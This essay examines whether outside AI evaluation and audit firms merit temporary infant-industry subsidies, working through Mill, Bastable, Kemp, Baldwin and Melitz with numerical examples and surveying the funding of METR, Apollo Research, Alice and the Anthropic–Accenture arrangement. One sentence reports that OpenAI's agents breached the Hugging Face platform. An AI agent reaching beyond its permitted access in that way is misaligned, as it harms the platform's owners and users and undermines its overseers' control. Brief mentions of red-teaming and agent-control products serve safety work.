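# Whether independent AI evaluation and audit firms should be subsidised as an infant industry

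## The infant-industry argument and the firms in question

Companies that build AI models do most of the testing themselves. A small group of outside organisations also tests the models or checks the companies' claims about them. Here, "evaluation firm" means any of these outside organisations, including charities. A government that could subsidise these firms has to decide whether to do so and, if it does, when to stop.

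One long-standing answer is the infant-industry argument from trade policy. According to this argument, a new industry starts out expensive or clumsy because its people have had little practice, and its costs fall or its work improves as they get more. Private investors will not pay for enough of that practice, because others will share in what the first firms learn. A government can therefore do good by supporting the industry for a limited time. The support should end once the industry can survive without it, and the gains after that should repay what the support cost.

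Workers in a country's first cotton mill may waste a lot of thread in their first year, and a yard of their cloth may cost more than an imported yard. By the fifth year the same workers can make it for less. Economists call this learning by doing, a fall in cost or a rise in quality that comes from accumulated practice. If some of the workers then leave for a second mill, its owner gets trained workers without having paid to train them. The second owner's gain is an externality, a benefit or harm that falls on someone outside a transaction. An owner who foresees this may never build the first mill. A subsidy (public money paid to a producer, such as a cent for every yard of cloth) can change that decision.

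### From Hamilton's bounties to Mill's annual grant

Alexander Hamilton, the first US Treasury secretary, actually proposed the cent a yard in his 1791 *Report on Manufactures*. He thought that habit, fear of failure and the skill of established rivals held new manufacturers back, and that foreign governments' payments to those rivals were a formidable obstacle too. He called bounties, as subsidies were then called, "one of the most efficacious means of encouraging manufactures". Unlike a tariff, a bounty does not make the imported article scarcer and more expensive for buyers.

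Irwin (2004), in *The Aftermath of Hamilton's "Report on Manufactures"*, found that within five months Congress had enacted virtually every tariff Hamilton recommended, but that it never seriously debated his proposed subsidies, known as bounties. James Madison thought bounties unconstitutional. Thomas Jefferson agreed, and added that their use was "almost inseparable from abuse". So the infant-industry argument entered the nineteenth century as a case for tariffs. The German economist Friedrich List, who had come across it while living in the United States, built it into a theory of national development in 1841.

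The version that economists still debate dates from 1848, when John Stuart Mill, in *The Principles of Political Economy*, allowed a single purely economic exception to free trade. He accepted a temporary duty to establish an industry that suits the country and lags behind foreign rivals only because they began sooner, provided there were good grounds for believing that the industry would later manage without the duty. Henry Sidgwick, in a later book with the same title, gave a more precise reason for state involvement. He argued that the community as a whole may recover the early losses even where no private investor could expect to.

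Mill later changed his mind about how to support infant industries. His letters in Bonar's *John Stuart Mill on Infant Industries* show that in 1865 he still recommended a duty that would last ten years, or twenty at most, and shrink towards the end. But politicians in the Australian colonies kept quoting him to support tariffs he had never meant to defend. By December 1868 he feared that protected firms would combine to make any temporary duty permanent, and he thought "an annual grant from the public treasury" safer. A correspondent of The Spectator (1911) pointed out that his reasons were practical and that he never withdrew the theory.

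Mill's annual grant suits AI evaluation better than a tariff, which would do little for a firm whose main rival is the developer's own testing team, or no test at all, rather than a cheaper foreign evaluator. But the fit is imperfect because outside evaluation has no import price to match, and some of the most ambitious work so far has had no price at all. In the case of cloth, sales of imports showed that people wanted it and what they would pay, so Mill could ask a new industry to show that it would one day match that price.

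### One engagement, from access to report

From August to October 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. In mid-October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. The company's stated reason was that some safety information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, so it lets outsiders see the information and report reasoned conclusions.

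According to the news site Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people about eleven weeks. METR held around fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

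In the central measurement, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, based on a combined index of test scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", with high uncertainty.

METR published its post on 5 November. It could state its highest-level conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching them. The post includes a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Outside readers learn what METR concluded and roughly where the gaps are, but must take much of the reasoning on trust. In other engagements the public may see less, since the full report can go to the developer alone.

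Most earlier work was narrower. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes how outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Access still varies between developers. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of partners but judged the terms to fall short of the employee-level access the company's chief executive had pledged in September.

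Public money can pay for staff, computing and tools, but none of these gives an evaluator access to a developer's systems. If access is the scarce input, a grant alone may produce little learning.

### Evaluation, audit and assurance

METR did two jobs at Anthropic. Its estimate of the speed-up was an evaluation, which measures what an AI system can do, how it behaves, how well its safeguards hold or, as in this case, what effect it has. The other job was closer to an audit, which means checking a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard and reporting a conclusion. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) compared part of a public document from August with a private version and other internal data. METR agreed that the models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's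 own early-warning threshold.

Such a review can be unfavourable to the developer. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey that METR considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk.

Assurance, the wider term, means giving others, such as customers, insurers or regulators, grounds to trust a system. Both evaluations and audits can contribute to it. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor relies less on the developer's word. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the lowest level and judged the top two not yet feasible, which leaves plenty to learn, as one would expect of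 an infant industry.

A financial auditor checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write, whereas the threshold in METR's review was Anthropic's own. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argued that the science does not yet support talk of "auditing", because developers do not make structured, standardised claims about risk and there are no settled methods for measuring the danger of losing control of AI. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) offers a partial remedy, in which evaluators build each evaluation around the developer's safety claims, try to verify or falsify them, and report the result publicly.

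If Cotra is right, supported firms would have to learn the work while helping to invent the standard for judging it. Success would be more valuable, since a good standard is useful to everybody. But it would be harder to promise success by a given date, and the infant-industry argument depends on setting one.

### Who the suppliers are

Non-profit evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, do much of the deepest work on the most capable models. Commercial red-teaming firms, such as Gray Swan and Humane Intelligence, attack a system as a hostile user would and sell the findings. Audit and certification firms check a product or company against a written standard. Some, like UL Solutions, built their business on testing ordinary products, while others, like the AI Underwriting Company, started with AI.

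Large consultancies have arrived more recently. Anthropic partnered with Accenture in 2026 to create a full-service evaluation practice. Accenture is an established company and could pay for its own learning out of its other business if it expected a return. The remaining group is state institutes, chiefly the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both test models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that developers fixed safety problems found by this testing. Taxpayers already fund these institutes, so they need no infant-industry argument, but a government could put more money into them instead of subsidising firms. The argument applies mainly to the non-profits, the red-teaming firms and the newer auditors.

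An independent verification organisation (IVO) is an evaluation firm that a public authority has licensed or designated to assess AI systems. The term refers to a legal status, not a separate kind of supplier. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) expect anything from an established firm to a one-person consultancy to seek it. California created such a status in September 2026 but did not require any developer to obtain an IVO's evaluation. Designation can help buyers decide which firms to trust, but it does not by itself create demand for evaluations.

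The independence of these suppliers is disputed. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from an association of evaluators, asks that developers neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, have no other significant business with them, and never make payment depend on the findings. A consultancy that also installs a developer's products for clients could easily fail the second condition. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argued that many of the Forum's own twelve members belong to one network, with overlapping boards, close ties to the industry and money from effective-altruist philanthropy. If he is right, these organisations probably already share lessons quickly, but they may also share blind spots, and a government that funded several of them might get less variety than it expected.

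### What the argument needs

A government could also decide to fund safety testing for ever, as it funds fire brigades, because the public benefits and nobody else will pay. That may be a good policy, but it rests on a different argument. The infant-industry case is for support that ends, and it needs all of the following to be true:

1. Evaluation firms can become viable without support within a limited time (the Mill test), and the later gains will exceed the cost (the Bastable test).
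2. Fees, investment and donations fall short of what the firms need in order to learn.
3. The firms get better or cheaper with practice, even though the models they test keep changing.
4. Part of the benefit goes to people who do not pay for it, including rival evaluation firms and the public.
5. A subsidy works better than a legal duty to obtain evaluations, a levy on developers, or more testing by the state itself.
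6. Officials can pick out the firms that deserve support.
7. The government will actually stop paying.
8. Someone can measure whether the firms are growing up, so that the government knows when to stop.

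## The tests a young industry must pass before it deserves support

Almost every new business loses money at first, so early losses alone don't justify government support. Over a little more than a century, economists narrowed the infant-industry argument by adding three conditions, and an industry can meet one of them and still fail the next.

Suppose a new industry, at first a single firm, does 20 evaluations of AI models a year. Customers will pay at most $0.7m for each, and the firm charges that. Because the firm is inexperienced, each evaluation costs it $1.0m in year 1. The cost then falls by $0.1m a year until it reaches $0.5m in year 6, and stays there. These numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of real prices.

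### The Mill test: viable within a limited time

The firm in the example passes the Mill test. It loses $0.3m on each evaluation in year 1, breaks even in year 4 and makes a profit from year 5.

Mill was thinking of industries held back only by a late start, which practice can make up for, but some handicaps remain however much a firm practises. Suppose each evaluation needs so much computing power and scarce expertise that its cost never falls below $0.8m, and the firm loses $2m a year for ever, however much it learns. The firm fails the Mill test, though a government might sensibly keep paying. If each evaluation spares the public more than $0.1m of harm, the benefit exceeds the $2m yearly subsidy. This is the fire-brigade argument for permanent funding, so anyone who relies on it should not promise that the payments will end.

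Mill also thought about what producers would come to expect. He wanted them never to count on support beyond the time needed for "a fair trial of what they are capable of accomplishing". In the example, the government could announce at the start that it will pay $0.3m per evaluation in year 1, $0.2m in year 2, $0.1m in year 3 and nothing after that. The payments would exactly cover the losses, and a firm that learned more slowly than planned would have to bear the difference. (Whether a government would keep to the schedule is another matter.)

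### The Bastable test: gains that repay the losses

An industry can pass the Mill test and still not be worth supporting. In *The Commerce of Nations*, first published in 1891, the Irish economist Charles Francis Bastable argued that those who wanted protection had to show both that the industry would support itself and that "the ultimate advantage will exceed the losses incurred during the process". He wanted the calculation to include interest on earlier years' losses, because that money could have earned a return elsewhere.

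In modern notation, an industry passes the Bastable test if

Σ Gₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ > Σ Lₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ

The sign Σ means "add up over the years from t = 1 to t = T", where t is the year, counted from the start of support, and T is the last year that counts. Gₜ is the gain in year t, the amount by which the value of that year's output exceeds its cost, or zero in a loss-making year. Lₜ is the loss in year t, the amount by which cost exceeds value, or zero in the other years. The yearly interest rate is r. Dividing by (1 + r)ᵗ converts a sum due at the end of year t into its present value, the amount that would grow into that sum if invested today at rate r.

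With r at 5% and T at 10 years, the example works out as follows.

| Year | Cost of one evaluation ($m) | Result on 20 evaluations ($m) | Present value ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | −6 | −5.71 |
| 2 | 0.9 | −4 | −3.63 |
| 3 | 0.8 | −2 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.6 | +2 | +1.57 |
| 6 | 0.5 | +4 | +2.98 |
| 7 | 0.5 | +4 | +2.84 |
| 8 | 0.5 | +4 | +2.71 |
| 9 | 0.5 | +4 | +2.58 |
| 10 | 0.5 | +4 | +2.46 |

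The losses are worth $11.1m today and the gains $15.1m, so the industry passes by about $4m. Without interest the margin would be $10m. Interest reduces the margin because the losses come before the gains.

If the cost stops falling at $0.6m instead of $0.5m, the firm still breaks even in year 4 and passes the Mill test, but from year 5 it gains only $2m a year. Those gains are worth $8.4m by year 10, less than the $11.1m of losses, so the firm fails the Bastable test. It would pass if gains were counted to year 13. The result therefore depends heavily on the horizon T, and a supporter of the subsidy can always propose a longer one. A long horizon is hard to defend in AI, since a method for testing this year's models may be useless in thirteen years.

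Bastable also questioned whether the country could have had the same gains more cheaply by leaving the industry alone. The American tinplate industry flourished after Congress gave it a protective tariff in 1890, but Irwin (2000), in *Did Late Nineteenth Century U.S. Tariffs Promote Infant Industries?*, estimated that it would have arisen about a decade later anyway and that the tariff failed a cost-benefit test. In the evaluation example, if better software would have brought the cost down to $0.5m by year 8 without a subsidy, the subsidy would have produced only the gains of years 5 to 7, worth $7.4m, and would fail the test. AI evaluation looks rather exposed to this problem, because the AI systems that evaluators use as tools are improving with or without subsidies for evaluators.

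The table also leaves out the risk that the firm never gets its costs down. The gains must be multiplied by the chance that it succeeds, so that chance must be at least 73% (11.1 divided by 15.1) for the subsidy to be worth paying. If the government measures progress early and honestly, it may be able to recognise a failure after one year and stop. It would then risk $5.7m instead of $11.1m, and the required chance would fall to about 58%.

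Bastable expected that careful calculation would usually count against protection. He also doubted that a legislature would calculate carefully, because producers who stood to gain would be lobbying it.

### Kemp's condition: learning that others can use

An investment that costs $11.1m and brings in $15.1m ought to attract private money. Suppose the firm can keep its know-how to itself, because its staff stay and its methods remain secret. It borrows at 5% to cover its losses. It owes $6m at the end of year 1 and $10.3m at the end of year 2, and the debt peaks at $13.5m at the end of year 4. The firm then repays the debt from its profits, clearing it during year 9, and keeps $4m a year from then on.

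So this industry passes both the Mill test and the Bastable test and needs no government support. A subsidy would give the owners $11.1m for doing what they would have done anyway. Kemp's condition therefore requires that the learning benefit someone other than the firm that pays for it. It is named after Murray Kemp, who called the two older tests a "dogma" in the title of a 1960 article. Negishi (2014), in *Mill and Infant Industry*, counts them among the doctrines that modern economists later criticised. In the recorded conversation *Arvind Panagariya and Shruti Rajagopalan Talking Trade*, the two economists trace the distinction behind Kemp's condition to James Meade, who in 1955 separated learning that stays inside a firm from learning that becomes available to its competitors.

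The outcome is different if rivals can copy the firm. By year 5 they have hired some of its staff and studied its published reports, and they can do an evaluation at the same cost. Competition pushes the price down to that cost, which is $0.6m in year 5 and $0.5m from year 6. Customers save $2m in year 5 and $4m in each later year. These savings are exactly the gains the firm would otherwise have made, and are still worth $15.1m, but they now go to customers. The pioneer covers its costs from year 4 onwards but never earns back the $11.1m. If it had borrowed, its debt of $13.5m would keep growing.

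If they foresee this, the pioneer will not start and banks will not lend to it, so society misses a net gain of about $4m. Sidgwick based his case for state help on this problem. He wrote that once the first firm has overcome the difficulties of a new trade, they may hardly exist for other firms, and competition then lowers prices to a level that is profitable for latecomers but not for the founder. Mill had already argued that nobody should expect investors to take losses so that "their successors may be benefited by their ruin".

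In this version the industry passes all three tests, and a subsidy is worth its cost. A government that covers the industry's losses for the first three years spends $11.1m, and customers gain $15.1m.

In the example, a subsidy changes the pioneer's decision only if copying sends more than 27% of the gains to others, because a pioneer that keeps 73% or more recovers its losses and goes ahead without help. Evidence that evaluation firms learn something from each other would not show that the share is this large. If the firms' customers are the AI developers, taxpayers would be paying $11.1m so that developers could buy cheaper evaluations, and the developers should arguably pay it themselves.

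### Baldwin's objection: support may not buy any learning

The argument so far assumes that a firm learns just by working. Robert Baldwin's 1969 article *The Case against Infant-Industry Tariff Protection* pointed out that a firm often has to spend extra money to learn anything, and that a tariff gives it no reason to spend it.

Panagariya illustrates the point with a firm that could make a million widgets at $95 each, while imports sell for $90. For another $5m, it could also develop a process that would cut the cost to $79 in the next period, but every rival would then copy it. The government imposes a $10 tariff, which raises the price of imports to $100. If the firm develops the process, its total cost is $100 a widget, so it breaks even now and makes nothing later, when competition lowers the price to $79. If it does not develop the process, it makes $5m and closes when the tariff ends.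 The firm does better by not developing it, so consumers pay more for widgets and the industry becomes no more efficient.

An evaluation firm could do the same with a payment for each evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs $1.0m in year 1, of which $0.1m goes on writing up methods and building tools for later use. The firm receives its $0.3m per evaluation whether or not it does that work. By skipping it, the firm saves $2m over the year's 20 evaluations and loses little in the long run, since rivals would have copied the tools anyway. The industry would then carry out many evaluations, but its costs would not fall.

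Baldwin's second argument was about skills that workers can take to other employers. A firm can get workers to pay for their own training by offering low wages at first, because they will earn more later, there or elsewhere. The spillover to other employers then does no harm, and again no protection is necessary. Apprenticeships work partly like this. But there is a limit to how much workers can pay. If salaries made up two-thirds of the cost of a $1.0m evaluation, closing a gap of $0.3m would mean cutting them by 45%. Few people could live on what was left, and most banks won't lend against what a trainee might earn later.

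Panagariya himself replies that Baldwin was attacking the tariff, not every kind of help. A government can support the knowledge directly, by granting a patent or by subsidising research or training. Mill had already called temporary protection "of the same nature as a patent". A patent lets the pioneer recover its costs by charging others for its method, but it also slows the method's spread, which is a drawback if the aim is to have many competent evaluators. A subsidy tied to creating and sharing knowledge avoids this, because it pays the pioneer to let others copy its method. The government could pay the $2m for the tools and write-ups on condition that the firm publishes them, and hold back part of the money until another evaluation firm has used them successfully.

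Officials would still have to judge whether the published material was any good. Some know-how is also hard to write down, and funding for training or staff exchanges may spread it better. A payment per evaluation still makes sense where evaluators learn by doing evaluations.

### Melitz's model: what decides whether support pays

The Bastable test is awkward to apply because costs, benefits and the level of support all change while the industry learns. Melitz (2005), in *When and how should infant industries be protected?*, simplified it. His model, in which firms learn only by producing, leaves out Baldwin's point.

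The model has a young domestic industry of many competing firms, whose costs fall to a floor as the industry's total past output grows. Each firm immediately learns from the others' production, so none takes account of the future savings its own output will bring. Learning does not spill over between countries. The foreign industry has finished learning and makes a similar but not identical product at a constant cost. A well-meaning planner can use subsidies, tariffs or import quotas. Melitz mostly ignores interest, reasoning that learning takes years rather than decades.

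In this model the best subsidy at any moment equals the gap between the current cost and the floor. Customers pay the long-run cost from the first day, and the subsidy shrinks as the firms learn. Added up over the whole learning period, the gap comes to what Melitz calls the fixed learning cost:

F = ∫ [c(Q) − c*] dQ, from Q = 0 to Q = Q*

Q is the number of units the industry has produced so far, c(Q) is the cost of the next one, c* is the floor, and Q* is the total output at which the cost reaches the floor. The integral sign means adding up the gap over every unit until output reaches Q*.

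In the evaluation example, each evaluation costs $0.5m above the floor in year 1, and this excess falls by $0.1m a year to $0.1m in year 5. With 20 evaluations a year, the total excess, F, is $30m. Melitz calls this cost fixed because it depends only on the learning curve. The industry must do the same 100 expensive evaluations whether they take two years or ten.

On the other side is a yearly benefit, the difference between what people gain each year from a mature industry and what they would gain without one. Support is worthwhile if

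T × (W₁ − W₀) > F

where W₁ is the yearly benefit to society with the industry at its long-run cost, W₀ is the yearly benefit without the industry, and T is again the number of years that count. If an evaluation is worth the $0.7m that customers pay for it, and they have no alternative, the difference is 20 × $0.2m, or $4m a year. It begins in year 1, because subsidised customers pay only $0.5m from the start. After seven and a half years it has covered the $30m. Over ten years the net gain is $10m, the same as in the earlier table before interest.

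Small changes to the example can move the result a long way.

| Version of the example | Fixed learning cost ($m) | Yearly benefit ($m) | Years to repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 30 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Cost falls half as fast | 55 | 4 | 13.8 |
| Cost stops falling at $0.6m | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| Cost starts at $1.5m | 110 | 4 | 27.5 |
| 10 evaluations a year, not 20 | 30 | 2 | 15 |

The second row is about the speed of learning, and the third is about its potential, or how low the cost can eventually go. Melitz shows that support can be a mistake however low the eventual cost, if the starting cost is high enough and learning is slow enough. The last row matters for AI evaluation because the industry has few customers. Firms need as many evaluations to learn the trade as they would in a big market, but fewer buyers benefit from the result.

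The case for support also depends on substitutability, which is how easily customers can use another product instead. When the mature domestic product costs as much as the import and does nearly the same job, having it adds almost nothing, but the learning cost is no lower. Melitz finds that a subsidy is then worthwhile only if the domestic industry ends up much cheaper than the foreign one. In the example, suppose customers could rely on a developer's own tests instead, and that these left them $0.15m better off for each evaluation they gave up. The mature industry would then add only $1m a year, and repaying the learning cost would take 30 years. An evaluation firm is a close substitute for the developer's own tests if it just reruns them, but not if it can find what the developer missed or if the public trusts its word more.

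Two of the assumptions fit AI evaluation badly. One is that firms learn from domestic producers but not from foreign ones, which Rajagopalan questioned. Melitz had some support from a 2001 study by Lee Branstetter, which found that knowledge spread far more within the United States and within Japan than between them. But evaluators publish much of their work online, so a country that paid for their learning would also be helping evaluators in other countries learn.

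Melitz assumes that learning eventually ends and costs stop falling, which he notes removes any motive for permanent protection. He therefore assumes much of the Mill test, which requires that an industry eventually survive without protection. The assumption is reasonable for steel rails, but AI evaluators study models that change every few months, and they may have to start learning again before they have finished.

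Melitz also found that a fixed import quota can work better than a subsidy that is hard to change. As domestic costs fall, customers buy fewer imports, and the quota gradually stops mattering. A subsidy falls only if officials cut it, and to set it well they must know how quickly firms' costs fall with experience, which firms have an incentive to misreport. AI evaluation has no flow of imports to restrict, so a government would have to design the subsidy to shrink over time.

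### When the missing ingredient is finance or reputation

The firm that kept its know-how needed no subsidy on the assumption that a bank would lend to it at 5%, but perhaps no bank would. In *Adverse Selection in Credit Markets and Infant Industry Protection*, Flam and Staiger modelled lenders who cannot tell which new firms are the risky ones. Loan terms meant for an average borrower then tend to attract the worse borrowers and put off the better ones, which is called adverse selection. The result is too little lending to the industry as a whole, and Flam and Staiger showed that a small amount of protection can then leave the country better off.

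In the example, the firm can clear its debt by year 10 only if the interest rate is below about 11%. At 12% it would still owe $2m. So a project that is well worth doing at 5% does not happen, even though nobody copies anything. This premise is separate from Kemp's, and the first remedy should be financial, such as a public loan or a guarantee to a private lender. A public loan at 5% would directly address the high interest rate. If the firm succeeds, it repays the loan in year 9, and a government that borrows at 5% has lost nothing. A subsidy would cost $11.1m even if the firm succeeded, and some of it would go to firms that could have borrowed. The owners' willingness to borrow is also modest evidence that they believe their forecast.

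Loans do not solve the problem of copying, though, because a pioneer whose rivals take all the gains cannot repay at any interest rate. Loans also do not suit an evaluator like METR in its work at Anthropic, because METR took no payment for that work and so had no fees to repay a loan with.

An interest rate of 12% may also be fair if many firms of this kind fail. It is not obvious why officials would pick the survivors better than a bank would. In analysing production subsidies, Flam and Staiger assumed that the government shares the firms' private knowledge, which is a lot to assume of a ministry dealing with a new technical field.

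Reputation is another obstacle. A new evaluator may do good work and still find no customers, because customers cannot judge an evaluation before buying it, and perhaps not afterwards either. Grossman and Horn, in *Infant-Industry Protection Reconsidered*, found that protecting newcomers until they are known often makes matters worse. In their model, firms choose how good their work will be, and bad firms can enter the industry as well as good ones. A subsidy that keeps all newcomers in business does not help customers work out which to trust. A public check on the quality of their work might, and it could cost far less.

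## Who pays for AI evaluation now, and whether private money is lacking

Some kinds of AI evaluation attract private money easily. Investors put $140m into one testing company in August 2026, and a month later a developer and a consultancy announced that they expected to spend at least $2bn between them on evaluation capacity. METR, by contrast, relies mainly on donations. A government that wants to fill a funding gap has to find out which kinds of evaluation lack money, and totals for the whole sector are of little use for that.

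### What Britain's £1bn market contains

According to the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), at least 524 companies operated in the UK's AI assurance market in 2024. They employed an estimated 12,500 people, or about 24 per company, and produced about £1.01bn of gross value added, which is the value of an industry's output minus what it buys from other industries. Gross value added includes wages, so it can be large even when an industry loses money.

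Most of this has little to do with testing frontier models. The government's definition of assurance includes developers and users who check their own systems as well as outside providers, which it describes as a relatively small part of the market. It also counts only 161 UK-based assurance firms, which suggests that many of the 524 are foreign companies with some British business. There is no separate figure for frontier safety testing, but its share must be tiny, since METR, one of the best-known organisations in that field worldwide, lists 25 technical staff.

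The government also projects that the market could exceed £18.8bn by 2035. Reaching that size from £1.01bn would require growth of about 30% a year for eleven years. The roadmap gives no calculation for the figure, which depends on Britain removing the barriers to widespread AI adoption. The projection is therefore about how much checking British businesses might buy if nearly all of them used AI. It would be a poor basis for predicting what anyone will pay for a test of loss-of-control risk in a frontier model.

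The government's list of obstacles is more informative. The four obstacles are unclear quality, a shortage of skills, poor access to information about the systems under test, and too little collaborative research. A shortage of finance is not among them, although the government did add an £11m innovation fund. Officials were making a case for government action, so they had good reason to mention a lack of capital if providers had complained of one. They also reported that 80% of the specialised UK-based firms showed signs of growth, which doesn't prove that the firms are profitable but suggests that investors haven't abandoned the industry.

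The quality problem could still make finance harder to get. A World Privacy Forum report cited in the roadmap found that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use metrics that could cause harm. If buyers can't tell the good tools from the bad, lenders probably can't either, and Flam and Staiger's argument about lending would then apply. This is only a possibility so far, and a check on quality would address it more directly than a grant.

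### Alice and METR

Alice, an Israeli company formerly named ActiveFence, spent eight years cataloguing harmful material on the internet and now uses that archive to attack AI models before their release. Dina (2026), in *Alice raises $140mn to stress-test the models Anthropic and Google ship*, reported that Apax Digital led the August funding round, which brought the company's total funding to $280m. Its chief executive, Noam Schwartz, told Bloomberg that the round valued Alice at close to $1bn, while Israeli outlets put the figure at $700m to $800m. Its customers include Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It also sells simulated attacks to other businesses that want to find leaks in the AI products they already run.

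Schwartz would not tell Bloomberg which models Alice had tested, citing confidentiality. Such confidentiality is normal in security work and helps explain the investors' interest. Customers pay to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, and nobody else needs to see the results. Rivals would also struggle to copy an archive that took eight years to build, so Alice can probably keep much of what it learns to itself. Under Kemp's condition, a subsidy for a company like this would mostly just transfer money to its owners.

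One funding round does not show that any newcomer could do the same. Alice already had a business in another field, and the $140m will pay for more than frontier testing. But investors have backed younger companies in related fields. RegTech Analyst's *White Circle raises $11m to hold AI accountable* describes the first funding round of a start-up that monitors and controls the AI businesses use. Its backers include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral. However, White Circle does not sell outside judgements on whether frontier models are safe.

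METR's funders are quite different. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), that project, which brings donors together around large causes, raised about $38m for Canary, a joint effort by METR and the research organisation RAND to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. About $17m of that was for METR, an eighth of what Alice raised in its August round.

METR has since named many supporters, including the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a technical-assistance contract with the European AI Office, so governments already pay some of METR's costs. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, but it uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of models that other customers pay for by the amount of text processed. If the developers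 stopped providing this, METR would have to raise more money or run fewer tests.

METR could probably use more money, but it seems to want it only from people with no stake in its results. In an earlier appeal for donations, its founder, posting as elizabethbarnes, wrote that hiring was the main limit on METR's work and that fundraising limited hiring "to some degree". METR needs people who could otherwise work for frontier developers, and their pay was rising fast. At the time, METR accepted gifts from some of the developers' employees, as long as these stayed below half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out any donation made by frontier company employees or at their direction. METR would be unlikely to turn down this money if it were desperate for cash.

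Other non-profits have found large donors. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Redwood Research, which investigated a breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36m grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Stan estimated the next wave of giving at $40bn a year and tied it to two stock-market listings. Even a thousandth of that would be $40m a year, more than twice METR's 2024 award. But much of the new money would presumably come from people who got rich from AI companies, and METR's rule would exclude any of them who still work at one. The giving would also rise and fall with the share prices of the companies being tested, which makes it an awkward way to fund independent testing.

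### Apollo Research charges its customers

Apollo Research does similar work to METR's but asks to be paid. Under its policy, *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it generally requests fair market value from the organisations it works for. It refuses any payment that depends on the outcome, and it takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate.

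In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, the organisation that had housed it as a non-profit project, to become a public benefit corporation. This is a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit and, unlike a charity, can sell shares. Apollo said that demand for its safety research and evaluations was growing quickly and would be hard to serve at scale under the old arrangement. The infant-industry argument would lead one to expect nearly the opposite complaint, that demand was too low.

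Apollo Research also set up a team to build products. Its main product, Watcher, lets a company's security staff control the AI agents that write its code, and Apollo's researchers use what they learn from these deployments, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026). Because thousands of companies use coding agents, Watcher could make Apollo less dependent on a few developers, but its success might also draw staff and attention away from testing frontier models. A government that later looked at Apollo's accounts could see a thriving company without learning whether evaluation covers its own costs.

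### The Anthropic and Accenture agreement

On 18 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Accenture would place evaluators inside the company, with access comparable to an employee's. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Its staff will evaluate and attack models, assess their alignment (whether they behave as their developers intend) and test the safeguards around them. The two companies also plan to work with other evaluators and developers.

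News reports made the funding sound firmer than it is. *Anthropic and Accenture to partner in frontier AI models evaluation* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Ya Libnan, described each company as "committing" at least $1bn over five years. Anthropic's own wording is that each "expects to invest" at least that much in building capacity. That spending might cover staff, training, computing or tools, so the figure does not mean that each company will buy $1bn of evaluations. If the companies invest what they expect and spread it evenly, they will together spend at least $400m a year, more than 20 times METR's whole award from 2024.

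Anthropic will pay for the work directly. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Anthropic also acknowledged that there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Stanciuc points out that Accenture is already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, so Accenture now has a large business to protect on top of its evaluation fees, which affects its independence.

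The agreement bears on the infant-industry argument because it is evidence against a general shortage of capital. Accenture expects to pay for its own learning, so a subsidy would pay for something it already plans to do. But Anthropic, the customer, has said that its own money is the wrong kind of funding, and providing more of it would not change that.

Anthropic uses both arrangements. In October it named METR, SecureBio and Accenture as its evaluators and said it was in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. It wants evaluators to hold no equity in the companies they assess and not to depend on them financially or operationally.

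The table lists the dated amounts. Their sum would not be meaningful because they mix grants, investment, planned spending and a measure of output.

| Source of money | Where it goes | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donors | METR | about $17m | October 2024 |
| Donors | Redwood Research | $36m | reported September 2026 |
| Investors | Alice | $140m ($280m in all) | August 2026 |
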